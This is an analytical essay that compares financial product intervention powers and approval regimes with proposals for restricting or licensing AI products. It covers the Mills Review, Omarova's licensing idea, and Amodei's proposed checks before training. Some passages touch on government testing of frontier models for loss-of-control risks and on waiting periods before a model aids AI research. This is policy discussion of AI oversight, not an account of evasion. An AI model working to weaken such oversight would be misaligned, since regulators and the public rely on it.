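# Product intervention powers as a model for restricting opaque AI capabilities

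## What product intervention powers are and what opacity means

A product intervention power lets a regulator restrict or ban a type of product, feature or sales practice across a whole market, whether or not any firm has broken a rule. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) used one in 2018 against binary options, which are contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. ESMA (2018) adopted the decision on 22 May. From 2 July, no firm could market, distribute or sell binary options in the EU to retail clients (members of the public rather than professional investors), even if it was licensed and had complied with every existing rule.

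A similar power over artificial intelligence would let a regulator limit or remove a chatbot feature because of the risk it posed, without first proving that its developer had broken the law. Whether that would be wise depends partly on how the financial powers work and partly on how closely an AI system that nobody fully understands resembles a financial product that its buyers do not understand.

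### How the power differs from other tools

Disclosure rules require the seller to describe a product's charges and risks but don't restrict the product itself. They help only buyers who read and can use the description. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's financial regulator until 2013, reported in its discussion paper *Product Intervention* (2011) that consumers had often ignored these disclosures or reacted to them in ways it had not expected. A regulator with an intervention power can act even when the seller has disclosed everything.

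Regulators can also deal with firms one at a time. The FSA could already stop a single firm from selling a particular product by varying or cancelling its licence. But rivals could keep selling the product, and a firm that gave up a profitable product voluntarily would risk losing customers to them. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) lists this "first-mover" problem among those the power helps it address in its guide *Product intervention power* (2020).

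Liability applies after the harm, when customers complain or sue and the firm pays. Adair Turner, then the FSA's chairman, put compensation at around £11.8 billion for mis-sold pensions and £3 billion for mortgage endowments, which were savings policies meant to pay off a home loan. The FSA still thought such redress would always be incomplete, and it noted that problems become harder to tackle once more firms have entered the market and more people have bought. An ASIC intervention order stops new sales, but it does not apply to products that customers acquired before it came into force, and it does not compensate those customers.

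Approval before release requires the maker to show an authority that a product meets set conditions before selling it, whereas an intervention power lets the maker sell until the regulator makes a case for stopping it. The FSA placed its new approach between rules on selling and approval in advance. Neither it nor ASIC wanted to be a general gatekeeper, in part because buyers might take the regulator's approval, or even its silence, as a sign that a product was safe. The FSA gave Malaysia's central bank as an example of a halfway arrangement. The bank required firms to notify it 14 days before launching a product new to the country, which gave it time to look into the product, but firms did not need its consent to launch.

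A regulator can use an intervention power without banning a product. In *The FCA's use of temporary product intervention rules* (2013), the regulator said it would probably keep bans for the most serious cases. It was responding to a consultation by the FSA on how its successor would use the new British power, which many respondents had called a "product banning power". ASIC lists milder options. It can confine a product to certain customers, allow sales only with personal advice, change the marketing, or prohibit commissions that reward staff for selling the product. It can also impose a feature-level restriction, which limits one property of a product while the product stays on sale.

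### From disclosure to intervention

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the FSA left product design largely to firms. It assumed that most retail products suited somebody and concentrated on advertising, disclosure and sales conduct to keep products from reaching people they did not suit.

The results were repeatedly poor. Complaints to the UK's financial ombudsman about payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job, rose from 1,832 in 2006–07 to 31,066 in 2008–09. The FSA had tried the standard remedy, better disclosure, for one group of investments that put customers' capital at risk, but customers still suffered significant losses. Most of the episodes on the FSA's list were failures of ordinary retail selling, some of them decades in the making, and had little to do with the collapse of the banks. The regulator blamed features of the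 market that disclosure could not fix. Many customers did not understand basic ideas such as compound interest. They rarely bought a pension or an insurance policy, and they might learn only years later, or never, that it was a bad one, so they could not punish a poor provider by going elsewhere.

The UK Parliament added the new power to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* as section 137D, through an amending Act of 2012, and it was fully in force from 1 April 2013. The power belongs to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over the FSA's work on conduct. The FCA can forbid authorised firms to enter into or promote specified kinds of agreement, or allow them to enter into such agreements only on conditions. Its rules may also make a forbidden contract unenforceable and let the customer recover money paid under it. According to a chapter of the FCA's handbook, *PROD 2.1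 Purpose* (2018), the rules can apply to products, product features or marketing practices, and the FCA can make rules lasting up to 12 months without consultation. Section 137D covers only authorised firms. Since April 2026 the handbook has also dealt with temporary rules for unauthorised persons, but under separate regulations on one class of investments.

In the EU, several bodies have held these powers since January 2018. ESMA's web page *Product Intervention* lists ESMA, its sister authorities for banking and for insurance and pensions, and the national regulators. The powers under the EU's rules on financial markets cover instruments such as shares, bonds, funds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), as well as types of financial activity or practice. ESMA may act only where national regulators have not dealt adequately with the problem. Its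 measures last at most three months but can be renewed, while national measures can be permanent. ESMA renewed its 2018 measures several times, and national regulators replaced them with their own between March 2019 and April 2020.

Australia was the last of the three to adopt the power. ASIC (2019) traced it to a recommendation of the country's 2014 Financial System Inquiry, and *ASIC finalises its regulatory guidance on its product intervention power*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, dates its start to 6 April 2019. Australia's power is in one respect the widest, because it covers financial products and consumer credit, including some short-term loans and buy-now-pay-later schemes that other parts of Australian financial law don't cover, and an order can bind people who hold no licence. ASIC may also direct an order at a single named firm. An order lasts up to 18 months unless the responsible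 minister approves an extension. Beyond these three places, ASIC (2020) counted the United States, Hong Kong and Taiwan among the jurisdictions with similar powers.

### Contracts for difference, binary options and leverage

On the day it banned binary options for retail clients, ESMA also restricted contracts for difference (CFDs). A CFD is a bet between a client and a broker on the change in an asset's price. The client never owns the asset. The broker pays the client the difference if the price moves in the client's favor, and the client pays the broker if it moves the other way.

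Clients usually make the bet with borrowed exposure. Leverage is the ratio of that exposure to the money the client has put down. Suppose a client deposits €1,000 and takes a position worth €30,000, a leverage of 30 to 1. A rise of 1% in the price earns €300, which is 30% of the deposit, and a fall of 1% loses the same amount. Before costs, the rule is simple:

return on the deposit = leverage × change in price

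Regulators control leverage by setting the smallest deposit, or margin, that a broker may accept. The ESMA decision required a margin of 3.33% of the position for pairs of major currencies and 50% for cryptocurrencies, which capped leverage at 30 to 1 and 2 to 1 respectively. At 30 to 1, a fall of about 3.3% wipes out the deposit, and a larger one can leave the client in debt to the broker unless some rule caps the loss. The decision was a feature-level restriction because the CFD stayed on sale, with less leverage and some added protections.

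A binary option can be a bad bet even without leverage. Suppose a client stakes €100 that a share index will be higher in five minutes, and the contract pays €180 if it is and nothing if it is not. If the client has an even chance of winning, the average payout is €90, an average loss of €10 per bet. To break even, the client would have to be right about 56% of the time. The terms are short and the calculation is easy, but it depends on the probability that the index will be higher in five minutes, which few people could estimate.

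### Three kinds of opacity

A product is opaque when someone who needs to know its risks cannot work them out. That person may be the user, the regulator or the developer, and the remedy differs for each.

When ESMA renewed its ban on binary options in September 2018, it referred to their "complexity and opacity for investors" (*European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466*, 2018). It reasoned that people can judge a market better over 90 days or more than over the very short terms then common. Plain wording can also obscure a charge. The FSA gave the example of an investment with a "98% allocation rate", which means a 2% initial charge. In AI, the user of a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations sees a reply but cannot see which stored details shaped it, or whether the developer has tuned the system to keep people talking, though the developer may know both.

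Regulators had a different problem with shadow banking, in which firms did the work of banks without being regulated as banks. Philipp Paech, a specialist in financial law at the London School of Economics, writes in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that this sector had reached some $60 trillion before 2008, almost entirely out of regulators' sight. He sees a similar problem in AI, where supervisors must police algorithms while firms disclose how they work partially, late or not at all. A simple example would be a developer that withholds its own safety tests from the authorities. *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, an OECD working paper by Paech and Cohen, lists the information gap between supervisors and firms among six challenges common to finance and the digital economy. Where a firm holds the information, reporting duties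 can close much of the gap, and Paech wants governments to establish them in advance. He also argues that regulators need authority to act on an assessment of future risk before harm appears, which is the idea behind product intervention.

Reporting duties do not help when the maker does not understand the product either, which happens in finance. In 2011 the FSA listed investment risks "not properly understood by the provider or distributor" among its warning signs. It described a medium-sized firm that had tested a fund against only a short period of past market data. The fund had also reached retail customers, although the firm had never assessed whether it suited them.

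Large AI models are normally opaque in this sense. The developer writes a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers (the model's parameters) until the outputs score well against the aims of the training. Nobody writes down how the finished model will behave. The developer can print out every parameter but still can't work out from them how the model will respond to a request that nobody has tried. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has only partly solved this problem.

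A financial contract, however complex, differs from a trained model because its maker has written down its terms. Given the document and a set of future prices, a competent analyst can calculate what each side owes. The maker may not know how prices will move or who will buy, but it can explore both by running the contract through more scenarios. With a trained model, part of the uncertainty is about the product itself. Each test shows how the model behaved in that test, but doesn't establish how far the result applies to other situations.

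The contrast has limits, since much of an AI product is ordinary software. Developers write the code that stores a chatbot's memories, filters its output and caps its use, and an inspector could read that code much as a lawyer reads a contract. A restriction on memory would apply to this readable code, even though nobody could say exactly what the model does with the memories it receives.

Financial regulators have mostly used "opacity" to mean that buyers have difficulty understanding a product. ASIC lists "the complexity or opacity of the product" among the factors that make significant detriment (actual or likely harm to consumers) more probable, along with others such as conflicts of interest and consumer confusion. Whether opacity alone could justify a restriction is a separate legal question.

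Responses to the British consultation on temporary intervention rules, which the FSA opened in December 2012, covered much the same range of views that people now hold about AI. Consumer groups welcomed a power to act on potential harm, one firm preferred wider approval in advance, and some in the industry objected to rules based on perceived risk or to removing products merely for being complex. In the AI debate, one position would give a regulator a standing power to restrict products and features already in use. Another would require developers to obtain approval before release, and a third holds that no new power is needed. The dispute is partly about whether opacity alone can meet the legal tests for a restriction and whether existing statutes already give regulators enough power over AI. It also concerns the financial record, specifically how much regulators knew when they acted in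 2018 and whether their restrictions reduced harm. The remaining questions are technical, including whether anyone can measure AI risks well enough to trigger a restriction and whether a restriction would hold once imposed.

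## The case for a standing power to restrict AI products

Supporters of a standing power argue that customers cannot always correct a bad product by refusing to buy it, and that a regulator who waits for proof of wrongdoing will usually act too late. The FSA made this argument for retail finance in its 2011 discussion paper. Much of it also applies to AI, but one part hardly does.

### The premises of 2011

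The FSA thought that competition in retail finance failed mostly on the buyers' side. A market with plenty of providers could still serve people badly if customers put no pressure on those providers. Buyers had trouble judging products, learning from their mistakes and punishing poor sellers. The FSA also blamed commission, because the advisers who might have helped buyers could earn more from some products than from others.

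Even so, the FSA wanted to intervene only where new competitors were unlikely to fix these weaknesses within an acceptable time and well-designed disclosure was unlikely to be enough. For example, firms might control the sale so closely that they could neutralise any warning the regulator prescribed.

The difficulty of judging quality applies fairly well to AI. The FSA objected to complexity that firms add to exploit customers, but accepted complexity that a product needs to work. A language model needs its complexity, so that complexity would not be grounds for objection on its own. But users still have trouble judging the quality of what the model tells them. They can tell whether a recipe works or code runs, but to check pension advice they would need the knowledge they were asking for. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, reported that around 26% of UK consumers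 trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to redress. The survey behind the review covered more than 5,000 people, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

The comparison with financial products is more mixed when it comes to learning from mistakes. People who use a chatbot every day notice many of its errors immediately, while a pension buyer may choose only once in a working life. But the delay depends on the decision, so someone who chooses a pension on a chatbot's recommendation will wait just as long to find out whether it was a good one, and may never find out. The FSA noted that investors often cannot tell, even with hindsight, whether a poor return came from the product or from the market. A user who decided badly after a long conversation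 with a chatbot could have similar trouble tracing the cause.

The premise that customers cannot discipline sellers by leaving is the weakest when applied to AI. A dissatisfied user can try a rival chatbot the same day, often for free. A chatbot's stored memories of its user might discourage switching, somewhat like the exit fees that worried the FSA, and Mills lists lock-in to suppliers among the risks for firms that build on AI. Still, these users and firms are much less tied to a supplier than someone locked into a 25-year savings policy.

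Losing customers also disciplines a seller only if those customers are the people harmed. Mills expects AI to make fraud faster, cheaper and more persuasive, and fraudsters will be satisfied with tools that help them commit it. The FSA built its analysis around buyers and did not need to address harm to third parties. The case for intervening against such harm is stronger than it was for most financial products, because users would not reduce it by shopping around.

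Mills's evidence on sellers' incentives is mostly about the future. He expects AI companies' business models to develop through subscription tiers, referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing. A company that earned a fee when its chatbot steered users to one insurer would have the same conflict of interest as an adviser on commission, and users might find the conflict harder to spot. Together, the premises of 2011 make a stronger case for a power over particular features and uses than for a power over models as such.

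### Acting on a forecast

The FSA intended to step in before harm occurred, which required judging how a problem would develop if nobody acted. Paech extends that approach to the digital economy. According to his university, his OECD working paper draws on eighteen case studies from the 2008 crisis and the later rise of digital finance. Three of the paper's lessons are relevant to a standing power.

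He argues for acting before harm appears because business practices settle around a gap while it stays open, and each year they become harder to undo. His example is the EU, where lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone some obligations on high-risk AI systems until 2028. Systems already in use before the new deadlines are exempt, so a longer delay lets more of them escape the rules.

Paech also wants rules to follow economic substance, so that activities that do the same thing and create the same risks get the same treatment, whatever they are called and whatever technology delivers them. A chatbot that recommends a particular pension to a particular person would then face the rules for advisers, even if its developer called the output general information. Paech favours this approach because regulators could close such gaps without waiting for a new statute. Developers would face some uncertainty,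 since they could not rely on a product's label to know which rules applied.

His third lesson is to write emergency procedures in advance. He contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank, where the authorities had prepared procedures to follow. Equivalent procedures for AI would specify who may order a feature switched off and what evidence they need.

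These cases involve failing banks, and they support planning more directly than they support product restrictions. Paech's article does not mention product bans, and he concedes that the digital economy is a harder case than finance. Supervisors after 2008 could at least agree that they wanted stability, whereas digital regulators have to choose between privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. An AI regulator with the power to restrict products quickly would have to make some of those choices under time pressure.

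### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, how AI could change retail finance by 2030, and the FCA published his review on 6 July 2026. Its first recommendation concerns the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities a regulator may supervise and those it may not. British financial regulation applies to activities, whoever carries them out. Mills worries that general-purpose models can provide services economically equivalent to regulated ones while remaining outside the perimeter.

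Mills recommends that the FCA consider a review of the scale, nature and impact of these models within three to six months. The FCA would examine how people use the models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm might result, and how the legal distinction between advice and guidance applies in a conversation. It would then change its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave both as they are.

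He also recommends "graduated intervention tools" that target specific activities without requiring the company to obtain full authorisation. His example is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring an activity within the FCA's remit on the FCA's recommendation. In the longer term, he wants the FCA to seek direct powers under that regime. He would also give the FCA and other sector regulators direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, under which the Competition and Markets Authority can already act. Finally, he would strengthen the FCA's powers over technology suppliers critical to the financial system.

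Mills concludes that the financial framework "remains fit for purpose" and warns against a rush to write rules, so none of this amounts to a call for an AI statute. Firms that responded to him wanted clarity about the existing regime and did not ask for a new one. He thinks present tools work while AI assists people or recommends options to them, but he expects strain once it prepares actions for a person to approve or acts continuously while a person only monitors. Both opponents and supporters of a new power can therefore fairly cite part of his finding.

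According to The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, Mills floated powers to make firms explain how their models reach decisions, to audit algorithms for fairness, and to fine companies whose systems harm consumers. Those remarks are separate from the review's perimeter recommendations and broader than them, since the recommendations concern the reach of existing regimes. Neither the remarks nor the review commits the FCA, whose board and executive decide what to adopt.

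It is unclear whether the perimeter review has begun. Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* that peers had been pressing the FCA on whether platforms such as ChatGPT should come within its remit, and in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* that the regulator was still considering a review on 10 September. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* that by 19 October the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into existing work and urging AI providers to make the limits of their financial guidance clearer. Mills's six months end in early January 2027. The FCA's published position is that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, but the solicitor Fatchett (2026) disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory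 perimeter?*

### An outline of the power

Mills and Paech supply parts of an AI power and leave much of the design open. The British rules on temporary intervention fill many of the gaps. In its consultation of December 2012, the FSA expected its successor to use them where a product was likely to cause significant detriment during the time an ordinary consultation would take. An AI version might look like this:

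| Element | Possible design | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Sector regulators in their own fields, and one designated authority for products that no sector covers | Mills wants direct powers for sector regulators; the designated authority is an analogy with the FCA |
| Trigger | Serious harm is likely before ordinary rule-making could finish | Analogy with the FSA's test; Paech supports acting on forecasts in general |
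| Measures | Warning, limits on users or settings, removal of a feature, ban | Analogy with the FSA's range; Mills wants graduated tools in finance |
| Duration | At most 12 months, with no renewal | Analogy with the British rules |
| Review | Published reasons at the start, a check midway, and consultation before any permanent rule | Analogy with the British rules, except the midway check, which is an addition |

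The sources disagree about what should trigger the power. Mills wants thresholds that focus on observed consumer harm, market distortion or regulatory arbitrage, meaning the use of gaps between rules to avoid them. A regulator that had to observe harm first could not do what Paech asks. The FSA's test is closer to Paech's position because it depends on what is likely to happen during a delay, but it still requires a prediction of significant harm, so ignorance about a product would not satisfy it.

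Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from bank regulation to suggest a way to make forecasts less arbitrary. Controls would tighten automatically when results on a test for dangerous capabilities crossed a threshold declared in advance. They would also be tighter for models that outsiders had tested little. An hour of testing with full access to a model's internals would count five times as much as an hour with access only to its outputs, though these weights are placeholders. The proposal covers systems that AI companies use internally and leaves released products for a later phase, so it supports a power to restrict products only by analogy.

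The range of measures matters as much as the trigger. Suppose a regulator suspected that a companion chatbot's memory of its users was encouraging unhealthy dependence. It could publish a warning, require the developer to switch memory off by default, confine memory to adults, or suspend the feature, and ban the chatbot only as a last resort. The FSA considered bans simple for firms to follow and relatively cheap to monitor, but it also expected firms to design near-copies that fell just outside the definition. A ban also takes the product away from people it suits, a loss the FSA would accept where the benefit to the majority was greater.

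### What a pause can buy

A temporary restriction deprives users of some of a product's benefits while it lasts. It can still be worth imposing if it helps the regulator make a better decision afterwards, and an invented example shows when.

Suppose a chatbot feature brings its users £1 million of benefit a month if it is harmless, and causes a net loss of £3 million a month if it is harmful. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20%. On average the feature is worth having:

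0.8 × £1 million − 0.2 × £3 million = £0.2 million a month

A permanent ban would therefore be a mistake on present evidence. If the regulator left the feature alone for three years, the expected benefit would be £7.2 million. If it instead suspended the feature for six months, found out whether it was harmful, and allowed it for the remaining 30 months only if it was not, the expected benefit would be 0.8 × £1 million × 30, or £24 million. The gain comes from stopping the feature in the one case in five where it does damage.

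The regulator could instead investigate while the feature stayed on sale. If that took the same six months, the expected benefit would be £25.2 million, and the suspension would have achieved nothing that an inquiry alone could not. The suspension is better only if an inquiry without it would take more than eight months. That could easily happen, because a developer has much more reason to hand over its test results quickly when its feature is suspended than when it is still on sale.

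The case for suspending the feature during the inquiry is also stronger if the harm is hard to reverse, which the FSA treated as one sign of a serious problem, or if the chance of harm is higher. If that chance is 30%, the feature loses money on average, so suspending it is better even if the inquiry takes just as long either way. These calculations assume that the inquiry reaches the right answer, and a less reliable inquiry would be worth less.

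A suspension can also cut off evidence, because nobody can learn how people behave with a feature that is no longer in use. A regulator that wants evidence would often do better to restrict the feature for most users, let a monitored group keep it, and make the developer's cooperation a condition of lifting the restriction. This does not settle who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence stays unclear, which is the main question for those who prefer approval before release.

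### Whether temporary measures stay temporary

Critics object that restrictions tend to stay in place. A regulator that lifts one takes the blame if someone is hurt, whereas few people notice the benefits of a product they never had. ESMA's three-month measures of 2018 give the objection some support, since they were renewed several times and then gave way to national measures.

The British design makes this kind of drift harder. A temporary rule lapses automatically on its expiry date, and the FCA cannot renew it. To keep the restriction, the FCA would have to make a permanent rule, in most cases after consulting on it. The FSA thought a year was long enough to do that, or for the problem to be solved another way. A restriction that survives this process is not evidence of abuse, because the FCA has had to make its case again in public.

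A regulator could get around the expiry of a temporary rule by issuing another in slightly different words, so an AI statute would need to bar a second temporary rule on substantially the same grounds. Expiry may also come too late. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, and at that pace a 12-month suspension could outlast the product it applied to, and a small developer might not survive it. These are reasons to set the limit for AI nearer to ESMA's three months than to Britain's twelve, and to require the regulator to publish at the outset what findings would end the restriction early.

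## The case for approval before release

A regulator can withdraw a product only after people have started using it, and by then some of them may depend on it. Italy's data protection authority prohibited Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023 and ChatGPT in March. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) consider both decisions justified but say that many users suffered emotional distress as a result. The authority had to choose between leaving people with a product it thought unlawful and hurting them by taking it away. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that it would not have faced that choice if the developers had needed to show in advance that their systems were safe and fair.

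One cited news report described Replika users who were distressed because the chatbot had suddenly begun to reject them sexually. That sounds more like a change to one feature than the loss of the whole product. If so, even a mild restriction on one feature can hurt people who have grown attached to it.

Withdrawal also comes too late for anyone the product has already harmed. Malgieri and Pasquale think some wrongs caused by AI are too serious for compensation to put right. Lawsuits take years, and a large firm can treat a small fine as a business expense. If a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded, so refusal is effective only if it comes before release.

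### Two proposals from finance

In *License to Deal* (2012), the legal scholar Saule Omarova proposed that firms should need a government licence for each complex financial product before they could market it. She reasoned that if regulators cannot control the risks that complexity creates, they should reduce the complexity, most directly at the point where firms design their products. She had in mind derivatives, securities backed by pools of loans, and similar instruments, which firms do not usually sell to the general public. She was concerned about systemic risk, the danger that losses at some firms spread until the whole financial system stops working. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the 2008 crisis, had pushed standardised derivatives onto exchanges but exempted individually tailored ones, which were the most likely to be complex and risky.

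Each product would have to pass three tests. Under the "economic purpose" test, the firm would have to prove that the product was socially and commercially useful. Under the "institutional capacity" test, the authority would assess whether the firm could manage the product's risks and keep track of its market. Under the "systemic effects" test, the authority would have to find that approval would not make the financial system unacceptably more fragile or raise other serious public policy concerns.

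The capacity test carries over to AI most easily. A developer that could not say how it would detect or correct dangerous behaviour in its own model might fail the test, however useful the model was. The purpose test would exclude fewer developers, because almost any developer of a language model could name many good uses for it.

Omarova put the burden of proof on firms because they have the best access to information about their products and the strongest motive to withhold it. She distinguished approval regulation from an ordinary licence, which anyone can get by paying a fee and completing the formalities. Under approval regulation, the firm must support its case with evidence, and the authority has discretion to reject it.

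Omarova modelled her proposal on the approval of new medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU's rules on chemicals, and the mandatory approval scheme for futures contracts that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission ran from 1974 to 2000. The futures scheme shows that a financial regulator can run advance approval for a quarter of a century. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could do the same for trained models, since an official can read the written terms of a futures contract. Omarova called the article an intellectual experiment and accepted that the idea might seem politically untenable.

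Eric Posner and Glen Weyl made a related proposal in the same year, in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*. The authority they proposed would approve a product only if people were likely to use it more for insurance than for speculation. They borrowed the idea from insurance law, which lets people insure their own house but not a stranger's. A wheat farmer who buys a contract that pays out when wheat prices fall is insuring against a loss, while someone with no stake in wheat who buys the same contract is betting. Binary options lasting a few minutes would have almost no chance of approval, because hardly anyone has a risk of that length to insure. Omarova noted that Posner and Weyl relied on a more traditional economic analysis of wasteful speculation, whereas she wanted to stop risk from building up across the financial system.

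The nearest equivalent for AI would be to ask whether people will use a product more for good than for harm. That is much harder to forecast, because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, compared with a handful for a derivative, and much of the evidence about how people divide their time among those uses appears only after release.

### Unlawful by default

Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) named the AI version of the argument "unlawfulness by default" in *From Transparency to Justification*. Policymakers tend to presume that a firm's AI is legal and to investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. Malgieri and Pasquale would reverse that presumption for high-risk systems. A developer would first assess its system's risks and certify the result itself. If the assessment showed a high risk, the developer would need approval from a strict authority, such as a data protection agency, before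 launch.

The developer would have to demonstrate five things about the system:

- security
- non-discrimination
- accuracy
- appropriateness
- correctability

The developer would also have to show that the system was not manipulative or unfair and had a legitimate legal basis and purpose. For software that ranks job applicants, the evidence might include error rates for men and women, proof that the rankings predict job performance, and a way for rejected applicants to get wrong data corrected.

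Malgieri and Pasquale took their definition of high risk from the draft of the EU's AI Act as it stood in 2023. That definition covered AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as toys, cars, lifts and medical devices, and eight areas of use, including employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure. A companion chatbot does not obviously belong to any of these categories, so Replika might never have needed a licence, even though it is one of their examples of a withdrawal that came too late. They did warn that the draft's list might be too rigid and wanted a wider scope.

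They would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies. They suggest, for example, requiring basic evidence of fairness, accuracy and validity once a system is used by, or affects, more than a million people. That would spare small developers, but most products that reach this threshold do so some time after launch. For those products, the requirement would work more like a compulsory inspection of something already on the market than like approval before release.

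A public authority would check a licence application by evaluating the developer's written justification. The public would see the justification or a summary of it, and the authority would review the risks periodically. The draft AI Act also required an assessment before sale, but did not require the developer to publish its justification.

Malgieri and Pasquale chose the word "justification" deliberately. They concede that it may be nearly impossible to explain why a deep-learning system reached a particular decision. A developer that cannot explain this could still try to show that the system's results are accurate, lawful and fair. The authority could therefore still license a system whose decisions its developer cannot explain, but it would have to rely heavily on tests, and tests of AI systems have serious limits.

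### Checks before training and internal use

For the most capable models, even a check before release may come too late, because developers use new models inside the company first. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed earlier checks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to slow development.

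Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out the main provisions. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, among others. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Outside evaluators would also work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

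Under another provision, a model significantly more capable than earlier ones could not contribute to research on making future models more capable until a waiting period had passed. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a trial version of 14 days, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait applies automatically, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, but the developer does not have to prove that it is safe either. The value of the wait depends on what people learn about the model in the meantime.

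The plan falls somewhere between an intervention power and approval. The government could block a model for unacceptable risk, but it would have to make that finding itself. But Amodei also wants capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one would stay blocked unless its safety and security had improved to match. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes the combination as close to a "license to train". The plan goes well beyond a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October, which would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

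OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and they want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing the next limit. The memo puts the burden of proof on developers more clearly than Amodei's essay does, but Parekh points out that it gives government no role and includes no means of enforcement. Amodei wants a law because he thinks a single company's defection could put the public at risk even if every other company behaved well.

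### Who has to prove what

An example with invented numbers shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose a new AI feature would bring its users £10 million of benefit but might cause an accident costing £1 billion. Blocking it is the better choice on average if

probability of harm × size of harm > benefit forgone

The two sides are equal at a probability of 1%. Suppose the evidence shows only that the probability lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%.

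| Probability of harm | Expected harm | Benefit forgone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £1 million | £10 million | Allow |
| 1% | £10 million | £10 million | Either |
| 5% | £50 million | £10 million | Block |

If the probability of harm could be 0.1% or 5%, neither the regulator nor the developer can prove whether a feature's expected harm exceeds its benefit. The same evidence would therefore leave the feature on sale where the regulator bears the burden of proof and keep it off the market where the developer does.

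Taking an average does not remove the problem, because two assumptions that both fit the evidence can lead to opposite decisions. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the average is 2.55%, the expected harm is £25.5 million, and the regulator should block the feature. If there is a nine in ten chance that the true figure is 0.1% and a one in ten chance that it is 5%, the average is 0.59%, the expected harm is £5.9 million, and the regulator should allow it.

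Supporters of approval can reply that one mistake is larger than the other. Allowing the feature when the probability of harm is 5% costs a net £40 million on average, while blocking it when the probability is 0.1% costs a net £9 million. On these figures, it seems sensible to put the burden of proof on the developer. But the result depends on the feature's benefit. If the feature were worth £40 million, perhaps because it helped doctors diagnose a disease, wrongly allowing it would cost £10 million and wrongly blocking it £39 million. A single burden of proof for all AI products would therefore be hard to defend. It makes more sense to require approval only for products with very large possible harms and modest benefits.

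The burden also affects how much evidence developers produce. A developer that can sell its product while the risk is unclear has little reason to pay for tests that might go badly. If it cannot sell until the range narrows, narrowing it is worth up to £10 million to the developer, depending on how much of that benefit it can charge for. This is Omarova's point about information, and probably the best argument for approval. It works well when the developer knows the risk or could find it out. When nobody knows how to measure the risk, the requirement amounts to a ban that lasts until the science improves.

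### Delay, capacity and incumbents

Approval delays good products along with bad ones, and in AI even a short delay can make a developer lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic recently postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that delayed every American developer equally would change their order less, but it would not delay their Chinese competitors. Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with strict controls on chip exports to China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that this would be enough. His group thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

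Approval also requires more work from a regulator than an intervention power does, because the regulator has to decide every application instead of choosing its cases. If it lacks the staff, it must either keep applicants waiting or approve products without proper review. Malgieri and Pasquale describe AI regulators as already short of resources. They suggest that licence fees could pay for more staff, and their plan leaves developers to assemble the evidence. Amodei would let licensed outside organisations do some of the testing. These measures would help, but officials would still need enough expertise to tell a good application from a bad one. They would also need a power to withdraw products, because some approvals would turn out to be mistakes. Malgieri and Pasquale present licensing as an addition to later enforcement.

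The FSA stated in 2013 that its successor had "no plans to introduce pre-approval of all products as a matter of course", and most of the industry respondents to its consultation agreed. This wording does not rule out approving some products in advance, and most of the AI proposals would require only that.

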